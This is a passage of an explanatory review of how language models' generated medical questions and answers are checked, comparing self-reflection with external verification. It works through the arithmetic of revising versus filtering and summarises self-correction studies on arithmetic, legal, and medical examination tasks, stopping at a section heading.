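# Self-reflection and external verification for checking medical questions and answers generated by language models

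## What a check on generated medical questions and answers can do

A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, can write examination questions as well as answer them. Developers of medical AI use these models to write both questions and their answers, often with a rationale. These generated pairs go into training sets for other models and into test sets that measure a model's medical knowledge. Some of the pairs are wrong, so they need to be checked before use. In self-reflection, the model that wrote a pair reviews it, and perhaps revises it, with no new information. External verification uses something the writing model did not supply, such as a document, a known answer, another model or a clinician.

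Developers use models to write medical questions and answers in large part because expert time is scarce. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that a single reference answer may require a physician to go through a patient's chart and exercise judgement, so datasets that physicians label in full tend to be small. Privacy matters at least as much. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) ranks it first among the motives, because text that isn't about a real patient can be shared without the consent and de-identification that real conversations require. Training on real notes is also risky because language models memorise parts of their training data, which is the reason *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) gives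 for using wholly synthetic notes. In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a small, locally run model write the training questions for hospitals that can neither share records with an outside company's model nor pay for expert labels. Generation also lets developers request examples of rare presentations instead of waiting for them to appear in the clinic.

### A wrong pair, in training and in testing

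Noonan syndrome is a genetic condition whose features include short stature, congenital heart defects and developmental delay. When asked about it, a model answered that it is caused by a mutation in the gene PTEN. *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (Ji et al., 2023) uses this answer as an example of a hallucination, a statement that sounds plausible but is false, and proposes an interactive self-reflection method for such errors. *Noonan Syndrome*, a reference chapter for clinicians (Roberts, 2001, last revised 2022), lists thirteen genes for the condition, and PTEN is not among them. PTPN11 accounts for about half of cases and SOS1 for 10 to 13%.

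The error can't be detected from the wording alone, because PTEN is a real gene and the sentence has the right form. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (2026), LLaMA-70B-Instruct hallucinated in 19.7% of its answers, even with passages provided, while 98.8% of responses received the top rating for plausibility. Errors of form are much easier to fix. When seven models wrote 420 questions for *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, 22 of the first attempts broke the structural rules, and a single standard follow-up prompt fixed them all. No comparable prompt exists for a wrong gene, because finding that error requires knowing the correct gene.

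A model trained on the PTEN pair learns its error. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of training on wrong answers using MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which models compute medical risk scores from patient notes. The notes came from real patients, but GPT-4 had extracted the clinical values, and scripts had used those values to calculate the reference answers, or labels. They estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to compute. They recomputed the labels with a newer model that could search the web and run code, then trained two copies of the same small model by reinforcement learning, one rewarded for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new. Both copies started at 28% on 50 cases for which physicians had worked out the answer. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%.

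The 13.5-point gap is probably near the top of the range, because the 50 cases came from those where the old and new labels disagreed most. The gap was 8.7 points on a set of 887 cases.

If the same pair is in a test set, any model that correctly answers PTPN11 is marked wrong. Ye and colleagues found that the original labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points. Most of the corrected labels also came from a model, so the size of the correction depends on that model's reliability. In 50 contested cases, physicians agreed with the new label 37 times and the old one only 10 times. This is good evidence for the direction of the change but weaker evidence for its exact size.

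A different problem arises when the same errors get into both the training and test sets. A model that has learned the wrong answer PTEN is then marked correct for giving it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned document pages, shows this effect outside medicine. The audit corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages. A model trained on the original labels gave the original label for 75.8% of those pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. The two models that scored best under the original labels were the two that lost accuracy after the correction.

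### Who checks, and against what

Anyone who wants to catch the PTEN pair has to choose who checks it and what the checker compares it with. The literature often treats these two choices as one. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a systematic review of 44 studies, puts self-reflection and verification in a single category. The category includes both the loop of Ji and colleagues, in which a model refines background knowledge that it generated itself, and a method that tests each statement against available evidence. The review reports a 20 to 35% improvement in factual accuracy for the category as a whole, so readers can't tell from that range how much of the gain came from reflection and how much from the evidence.

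Keeping the choices apart gives a grid of nine cells, filled in here for the PTEN pair.

| Who checks | Against nothing new | Against retrieved text | Against a gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Rereads its answer and decides whether PTEN is right | Compares its answer with a gene table that a search returned | Learns that the key names PTPN11 and answers again |
| Another model | Judges the answer from its own training | Compares the answer with the gene table | Marks the answer wrong by the key |
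| A person | Judges the answer from memory | Reads the gene table and decides | Marks the answer wrong by the key |

Self-reflection is the top left cell. The other eight cells are all external verification, but they differ considerably in what they can catch. A second model with nothing to consult may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. A human reviewer can also miss errors. In *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025), at least three clinicians labeled each statement in the machine-written answers. When the winning label was "inappropriate", meaning that the statement could harm a patient, only about half of the clinicians had chosen it.

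A gold label is the answer that scorers treat as correct, though MedCalc-Bench shows that such a label can be wrong. A newly generated pair usually has no gold label, because the only existing answer is the one that needs checking. The right-hand column therefore applies to researchers who test models on old examinations, but mostly not to those who build new ones. A result that depends on telling the model whether its first answer was right is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with a thousand new pairs.

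Staged verification belongs in the middle column, in any of the three rows. It breaks the comparison with a text into separate steps, and the PTEN pair shows why that might help. A passage saying that PTPN11 is the most common cause of Noonan syndrome is relevant and true, but it does not rule out PTEN as a rarer cause. To rule it out, the checker needs something like Roberts's table, which lists the established genes and notes that a few others have been found in fewer than ten people each. So the checker first checks whether the passage is about the genetics of Noonan syndrome, then whether it is complete enough to settle the matter, and only then whether it supports the claim. Gupta and colleagues had clinicians follow a similar sequence, judging whether an answer addressed the question and whether each statement belonged in it, and then whether each cited abstract supported the statement,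 contradicted it, was neutral or was irrelevant.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses the same kind of document earlier, before the model answers. A system fetches passages and gives them to the model to base its answer on, but this does not ensure that the answer is faithful to them.

Self-consistency adds no outside information, because the developer samples several answers to one question from the same model and accepts the answer that most of them share. The other samples will probably outvote PTEN if it was a slip, but they will confirm it if the model has firmly associated the gene with the syndrome. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their relabelling, which ordinarily required at least four of five runs to agree. The runs shared a model and a prompt, so a consistent misreading of a scoring rule would pass the vote.

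Projects tend to combine several kinds of check. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used a model from one family to draft the questions and models from another to answer them, so that the questions and answers would not share one family's biases. An automatic verifier then compared the figures in each question with source records, among other tests. Finally, a practising internist reviewed the 160 questions, and an expert corrected 40 of them.

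### The arithmetic of revising

A check on generated question-answer pairs is useful only if a developer acts on the results. The developer can revise, by having the checker rewrite whatever it flags, or filter, by discarding the flagged pairs. These two approaches have very different tradeoffs.

Take revising first. Let *a* be the share of pairs that are right at the start, *b* the share of right pairs that the revision breaks, and *c* the share of wrong pairs that it fixes. The share right afterwards is

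*a* − *ab* + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 question-answer pairs are right, and that revision breaks 3% of the right pairs and fixes 20% of the wrong ones. It then breaks 27 pairs and fixes 20, which leaves 893 right. The number falls even though the checker is almost seven times as likely to fix a wrong pair as to break a right one, because there are nine times as many right pairs to break. If *a* is the share of pairs that are right before revision, *b* the share of right pairs it breaks and *c* the share of wrong pairs it fixes, revision increases the number of right pairs only if *c*/*b* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). Here *a*/(1 − *a*) is 9, so a checker that breaks 3% of the right pairs must fix more than 27% of the wrong ones.

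*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) similarly splits self-correction into a model's ability to keep its right answers and its ability to correct its wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls *b* the harm rate and *c* the recovery rate, and reports counts that show how much the starting accuracy matters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B began with 230 right answers out of 1,319. When asked to reconsider, it changed 44 of them to wrong answers and corrected 381 wrong ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B began with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270, then lost 159 and corrected 122. Both models corrected 35% of their errors. The larger model lost only 5.4% of its right answers, compared with 19.1% for the smaller one, but its overall accuracy fell while the smaller model's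 rose.

The same pattern can appear within a single test. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, self-correction by five models made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on the easy questions and by 1.1% on the hard ones, where fewer answers were correct to begin with.

Repeating the revision does not solve the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the formula repeatedly and show that, if *b* and *c* stay constant, accuracy settles at *c* divided by (*b* + *c*), whatever its starting value. For the figures above, that is about 87%. A set that starts with 700 right pairs in 1,000 rises towards 870, reaching 739 after one round. A set that starts with 900 falls towards the same level, reaching 893 after one round and 888 after two. In their experiments on eight models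 and eight datasets, the measured curves closely followed the predicted ones, but none of the experiments let the models consult outside evidence.

This matters more as models improve. Four models in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing examination. If 97% of answers start out right, a reviser that makes 3% of those wrong would have to correct 97% of the wrong ones just to keep accuracy the same. Generated pairs may well start with a lower share right, since a model can write a bad question as well as a bad answer. A developer who does not know that share cannot tell whether revision will raise or lower accuracy.

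### The arithmetic of filtering

A filter's sensitivity is the share of wrong pairs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right pairs that it doesn't flag. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 96%, a filter applied to the same 1,000 pairs discards 50 of the 100 wrong pairs and 36 of the 900 right ones. Of the 914 pairs that remain, 50 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5.5%.

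This filter misses half the errors, and about two in five of the pairs it discards are correct. It still nearly halves the error rate, because filtering improves a set whenever the checker flags a larger share of the wrong pairs than of the right ones. The condition for revising to improve a set is much stricter.

The same checker could produce both worked examples if it rewrote only the pairs it flagged, spoiling three in four of the right ones and repairing two in five of the wrong ones. It would then spoil 27 of the 36 right pairs it flagged and repair 20 of the 50 wrong ones, giving the 893 right pairs in the earlier example. Revising with this checker leaves 10.7% of the set wrong, while filtering leaves 5.5% of the remaining pairs wrong. Filtering also removes 86 pairs, which matters little if a model can easily write more. The loss matters more if the filter tends to remove the rare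 diseases or hard cases for which the developer wanted generated questions.

A sensitivity of 50% is realistic. For *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building clinical language models, a clinician audited 60 items of synthetic training data and found factual errors in 6. Two language models judged the same items, and each caught 3 of the 6. Under a stricter rule, which rejected any item with a low mark on any of several criteria, one judge caught nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected for any reason, and the other caught eight. But the first judge accepted only 33 of the 50 items that the clinician had accepted, and the second accepted 39.

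The first judge's strict rule would keep 604 of the 1,000 pairs, 1.7% of them wrong, and discard 306 good ones. These figures are rough because the rates behind them rest on ten rejected items. Anyone who sets a threshold has to give up some good pairs to remove more bad ones, and the strict rule looks like the better choice for a test set, where a few hundred sound questions may be enough.

### Three outcomes that studies measure

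Experiments on checking do not all measure the same result. In some, a model answers existing questions, reviews its answers and answers again, and researchers count how many match the gold labels. The Japanese examination study measured this kind of accuracy, but without the review. Most experiments on self-reflection also measure accuracy on existing questions, because these come with an answer key and take almost no effort to score.

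Others judge the quality of the generated pairs themselves, which usually requires experts. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), fifteen physicians reviewed generated questions and answers with the patient's complete chart open, two physicians to each entry. The researchers kept 508 questions, requiring each answer to satisfy at least one of its two reviewers. This lenient rule avoids discarding good entries, but it also lets through some that the second physician would have rejected.

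Success at answering existing questions does not automatically carry over to generated question-answer pairs, because existing questions have already been edited. A model that reviews its answers to a licensing examination therefore never encounters an ambiguous question. "Which gene causes Noonan syndrome?" is ambiguous because any of thirteen genes can cause it, and an answer key that lists only PTPN11 would mark twelve correct answers wrong. In the *MeditronFO* audit, the clinician marked 10 of the 60 items as having an ambiguous question and 6 as having a factual error.

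The remaining outcome is the accuracy of a model trained on the pairs. Li and colleagues measure this by training a fresh model on the generated questions and testing that model on established medical tests. This result matters most to a developer who wants training data, but it is also the least directly tied to the check. It depends on the number, variety and difficulty of the pairs as well as their correctness, so an experiment has to hold the first three constant to isolate the effect of checking. Ye and colleagues came close to this by changing only the labels. Their better labels raised accuracy by 13.5 points on the contested cases and by about one point on other medical tests, two of which were revised versions of MedCalc-Bench itself.

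## Self-correction without feedback on reasoning and legal problems

In early 2023 several research groups reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. Kim and colleagues, for example, reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Later that year Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated these experiments and found that the gains depended on the answer key, which the earlier researchers had used to decide when a model should stop revising.

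Huang and colleagues used the same two tests and added 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer by combining several facts from memory. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback on it, then answered again with the feedback in view. Each model went through this cycle at most twice per question. In a separate condition, the researchers stopped the cycle as soon as an answer matched the test's answer key.

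| Model and test | First answer (%) | After one review | After two reviews | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
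| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the gold labels, no model finished above its starting score on any test. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than fixed a mistake. Scores fell much more on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options tend to look relevant and asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

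Accuracy fell with every wording of the request tested, but by different amounts. With the mildest wording, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question out of 200. With the same wording, Llama-2 fell from 64% to 24% on CommonSenseQA after one review.

### How an answer key produces a gain

When researchers stop the cycle at the first right answer, no later review can make that answer wrong. This sets *b*, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, to zero, so any wrong answer that revision corrects raises the score.

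Gold labels also reveal information, because a model that has to try again can infer that its last choice was wrong. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, it would have corrected half its errors within two rounds and raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Its measured accuracy with gold labels was 89.7%, so random guessing could explain most of the gain without any reflection.

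Huang and colleagues found that an unclear first prompt can also make self-correction appear to help. Madaan and colleagues, who introduced Self-Refine, had asked models to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback step made clear that the model had to use all of them. Coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67% in the original experiment. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words at the first attempt, and Self-Refine then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

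### Review against a vote at equal cost

One round of review takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five. A developer could use those calls for a self-consistency vote instead, so Huang and colleagues argue that a method using several responses should have to beat a vote among the same number of responses.

They applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and respond again. A single answer scored 76.7% on GSM8K. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Voting among three samples scored 82.5%. A slightly later version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one round of review, which also takes three calls.

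### Finding an error and fixing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) examined this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by testing whether models could find an error separately from whether they could correct it. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve problems step by step in five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in the solutions to four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth.

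The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly, but the models did badly. GPT-4, the best of the five, correctly located the error or reported that there was none for 52.9% of the solutions. PaLM 2 was right on at most 24.7% of the solutions it had written itself.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the marked location of the faulty step. The model dropped that step, sampled a different one and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made between 0% and 11% of the right answers wrong. Right answers could also be affected because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. With a randomly chosen location, the model corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong. The percentages for right answers are rough, since most tasks had only 45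 solutions with right answers.

Even knowing where the mistake is doesn't guarantee that correction will raise overall accuracy. For the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

These results help explain why a model reviewing its own answer tends to repeat its mistake. It uses the same learned knowledge to produce the answer and to judge it, so a step that looked right the first time will usually look right again. In sorting and tracking tasks, telling the model where the mistake was sufficed because it could often do the step correctly on another attempt. A false medical fact is probably harder to correct, because telling the model that PTEN is the wrong gene for Noonan syndrome doesn't tell it that the answer is PTPN11.

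Models also fail to correct some errors because the errors appear to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 models without special reasoning training identical errors, presented either as the user's or as the model's own. The models' success at reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be their own, although they evidently had the knowledge to correct it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. These errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore isn't enough for most natural errors, plausibly because the models lack the knowledge to correct them.

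*RiddleBench* (2025) reports a larger difference for QwQ 32B, a model trained for reasoning. QwQ 32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed solutions and 44.1% of another model's. Puzzle difficulty may explain part of that gap, because a model's own errors fall on the puzzles it finds hard.

Models also don't always correct the errors they find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) collected models' wrong solutions to harder GSM8K problems and asked each model to judge and correct its own. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Because Li tested only wrong solutions, the 81.5% could partly reflect a tendency to label any solution wrong, and we can't tell how many right answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

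Li also put each model's own guess at the error's location into the prompt. Corrections fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude, but rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 for DeepSeek-Chat. A wrong guess may direct the model away from the actual error.

Repair remains difficult even with outside feedback. In *Seq@K* (2026), annotators compared 842 revisions with the feedback that had prompted them. They found that 44% of the revisions addressed all of the feedback and 22% addressed none of it. Some of the revisions that addressed all of it broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

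### Models trained to correct themselves

Studies from 2024 supported the 2023 result for ordinary prompting. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produced successful self-correction in general tasks. It found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning, and in tasks unusually suited to it, such as those whose answers divide into parts that can be checked separately. *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama model. Reflection brought no improvement on GSM8K and no significant improvement on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

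The clearest exception came from training. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. The resulting models mostly left their answers unchanged, or corrected the errors in the examples better than their own. The researchers then developed SCoRe, which trains a model on its own pairs of first and second attempts. An early stage keeps the first attempt close to the original model's while rewarding a correct second attempt. A later stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse.

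On 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% after it reviewed its answers. With Self-Refine, its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.8%. The model trained with SCoRe improved from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the difference came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The untrained model did this on 15.8% of all the problems and the trained model on 1.4%, while the share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the trained model improved from 52.4% to 64.6%.

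With SCoRe, a simple vote over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions, having the model revise each one and then voting raised it by 10.5 points within the same budget of 32. So review can beat self-consistency when the model is trained to review. However, the training needed problems with known answers, which are plentiful for mathematics and code but scarcer for clinical questions.

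### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and they often check and revise it as they go. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), these models correct themselves even without explicit evidence of an error, which standard models rarely do. They can also recover from errors in their working. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models by inserting errors into their reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only one whose accuracy did not drop meaningfully.

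Reasoning models gain little accuracy from checking an answer they have already reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They counted everything a model wrote after first reaching an answer as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

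That is still a gain, whereas the models of 2023 lost accuracy. Training on solutions with more reflection also helped, mainly by improving the first answer. Two small models scored 4.05 points higher when trained on solutions with six candidate answers than on solutions with one, and 3.75 of those points came from the first answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that in small models, including reasoning models, accuracy falls once self-correction exceeds a certain length.

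A developer who wants to check an answer would normally ask for a separate review. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine added 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The review may have gained so much on GPQA by repairing a problem with the first prompt, because the starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from a reasoning model's output, stayed close to its starting scores on most tasks.

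The same benchmark allows a comparison with external verification because it tested Reflexion, a method in which a model writes reflections on its failed attempts, both with and without outside tools. Reflexion lost 18.8 points on GSM8K and 11.2 on HotpotQA without the tools, but gained 3.4 and 7.2 with them. Tie and colleagues note that Reflexion was designed around such tools, so the version without them was a weak form of self-reflection.

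The most recent evidence is more favourable to self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) let five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, revise their answers without outside feedback. Accuracy pooled across the models rose on every test. It improved most on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula and are hard to solve but easy to check. Review removed about two thirds of the errors on these problems. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

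When answers were harder to check, the number of wrong answers that models corrected was closer to the number of right answers they spoiled. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6% of the questions and spoiled its answers to 9.3%, and its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 6.5 and 7 points, but they started at only 13.5% and 16.5%, respectively. Models with scores that low have few right answers to spoil, and even guessing again might raise their scores.

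Gemini 3 Pro started with higher accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Self-correction raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The model changed about 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 25% of its wrong answers. At those rates, a set of 1,000 answers that was initially 90% right would lose 31 right answers and gain 25.

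Huang and colleagues' finding of a universal decline therefore no longer holds. Their explanation holds up better, because self-correction still works best where a model can check an answer without already knowing it. Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks that two model judges rated as easier to verify. A model cannot check a medical fact, such as which gene causes a syndrome, in this way. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with self-consistency, so a vote using the same number of calls might have produced larger gains.

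Open-ended writing remains difficult even for reasoning models. In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), eight models wrote trick questions for a psychological test, each of which needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. Three model judges passed only 59 of the first 256 questions. The models then explained what was wrong with their failed questions and tried again, which raised the average pass rate from 23% to 44%. The rate could not have fallen, because the models retried only the questions that had failed. Of the 120 failures that the researchers could classify, 97 were followed by a failure of the same kind. Models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the others.

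### Revising or starting again

If a model's review is unreliable, discarding a suspect answer and writing a new one may be better than editing the old one. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, compared the two approaches on nine tests with GPT-3.5 and two small open models. In their method, the model judges its answer and starts again from the question if it finds the answer wrong. It uses a store of past errors prepared by a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, with a corrected solution and a general lesson for each error.

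To test how each approach handles bad feedback, the researchers started with correct verdicts from the answer key and reversed a growing share at random. The accuracy of Reflexion and of ReflectEvo, a trained form of revision, dropped sharply as more verdicts became wrong. Regeneration lost accuracy more slowly and remained more accurate than both throughout. This fits the idea that editing an answer can preserve its old errors and add new ones from the feedback.

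Without the answer key, the small model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.1% with regeneration and 52.6% with Self-Refine. When it answered only once, it averaged 64.2% after seeing worked examples and 68.2% with the store of errors in its prompt, so the store alone accounts for the whole improvement over worked examples. GPT-3.5 did gain from regeneration, scoring 69.9% with it and 66.0% with the store alone. The comparison is therefore decent evidence against Self-Refine in older models, but weaker evidence that regenerating the answer caused the improvement.

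### Legal and financial questions

One of the nine tests came from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 scored 44.2% when it answered once after seeing worked examples and 28.4% with three rounds of Self-Refine. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.4% and 46.3%, respectively. The percentages fit a test of 95 questions, in which case Llama's two scores would differ by only two questions.

The review may not account for all of GPT-3.5's larger drop, of 16 points, because the methods probably began from different prompts. Even when the researchers sampled three answers and used the answer key to pick the best, GPT-3.5 reached only 32.6%, well below the score of its single answer after worked examples.

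An answer key can make reflection look much more effective than it is on the same legal questions. GPT-3.5 scored 85.3% using Reflexion with gold labels to identify which answers to revise. Many LegalBench tasks ask for a yes or a no, so marking an answer wrong reveals the right one. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) has a similar limitation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved considerably after reflecting on 43 logic-game questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but they had first received feedback on which of their answers were wrong.

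*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports a more encouraging legal result. Earlier work had split the examination's complex questions into separate true-or-false judgements. Here the researchers kept the original question format, fine-tuned one model on it and had the model verify its own answers. It scored 96 on the 2024 examination, where the pass mark was 93. The score reflects both the fine-tuning and the self-verification, so it does not show how many marks the self-verification contributed.

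For finance, Li and colleagues tested regeneration on news headlines about commodity markets. GPT-3.5 classified 53% correctly with Self-Refine and 71% with regeneration, and Llama-3.1-8B classified 65% and 73%. Both models did better with regeneration, but the figures compare only two ways of correcting an answer and do not show whether Self-Refine was worse than keeping the first one.

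## Models reviewing their own medical answers and diagnoses

Medical examinations have answer keys, so researchers can measure self-correction on them much as Huang and colleagues did on arithmetic and general knowledge in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested self-correction in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on MedQA (questions from the United States medical licensing examination), HeadQA (questions from Spanish specialist examinations) and PubMedQA (questions about the findings of research abstracts). Reviewing their own answers changed the models' accuracy by at most two percentage points. Both models did slightly better on MedQA and slightly worse on PubMedQA.

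Each model first answered in the role of a physician, reasoning step by step. A second prompt gave it the role of a critical reviewer and showed it the question, the previous answer and the reasoning behind it. If the reviewer found no factual error or logical flaw, it reported that it was satisfied, and that answer became final. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, and the review began again. If the reviewer was still not satisfied after ten reviews, the researchers took a majority vote over all the answers the model had given. The prompts did not reveal whether an answer was right.

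| Model and test | Before review (%) | After review (%) | Right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 87.80 | 88.80 | 439 and 444 of 500 |
| GPT-4o, HeadQA | 91.39 | 90.57 | 223 and 221 of 244 |
| GPT-4o, PubMedQA | 70.80 | 69.00 | 354 and 345 of 500 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | 74.80 | 76.00 | 374 and 380 of 500 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HeadQA | 79.10 | 79.10 | 193 and 193 of 244 |
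| GPT-4o-mini, PubMedQA | 71.60 | 69.60 | 358 and 348 of 500 |

The MedQA counts are based on an assumed 500 questions, although Zhan and colleagues list a test set of 1,273. A score of 88.80% is impossible with 1,273 questions, because 1,130 right answers make 88.77% and 1,131 make 88.85%. A score of 76.00% is also impossible, because it falls between 967 and 968 right answers. With 500 questions, all four MedQA scores match whole numbers of right answers. The models may have answered a sample of that size, or the researchers may have rounded the MedQA scores to one decimal place and added a zero. If the models answered the full set, the gains would be about 12 and 15 questions instead of 5 and 6.

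Changes this small are weak evidence of harm. The loss of two questions on HeadQA could easily be chance. The losses of nine and ten on PubMedQA look more like a real decline, especially since both models show one, but their significance depends on how many answers changed in each direction, and the scores show only the net change. Suppose GPT-4o changed 14 right answers to wrong ones and 5 wrong answers to right ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A split of 10 to 1, which gives the same net loss, would occur about 1% of the time. Across the three tests, which had 1,244 questions in total, GPT-4o went from 1,016 right answers to 1,010 and GPT-4o-mini from 925 to 921. Review therefore barely changed either model's total, and it required at least one extra call per question.

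Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Stav and colleagues found small gains with newer models on questions that are hard to check, so repeating this experiment today might show a slight gain.

### Wrong answers that pass review

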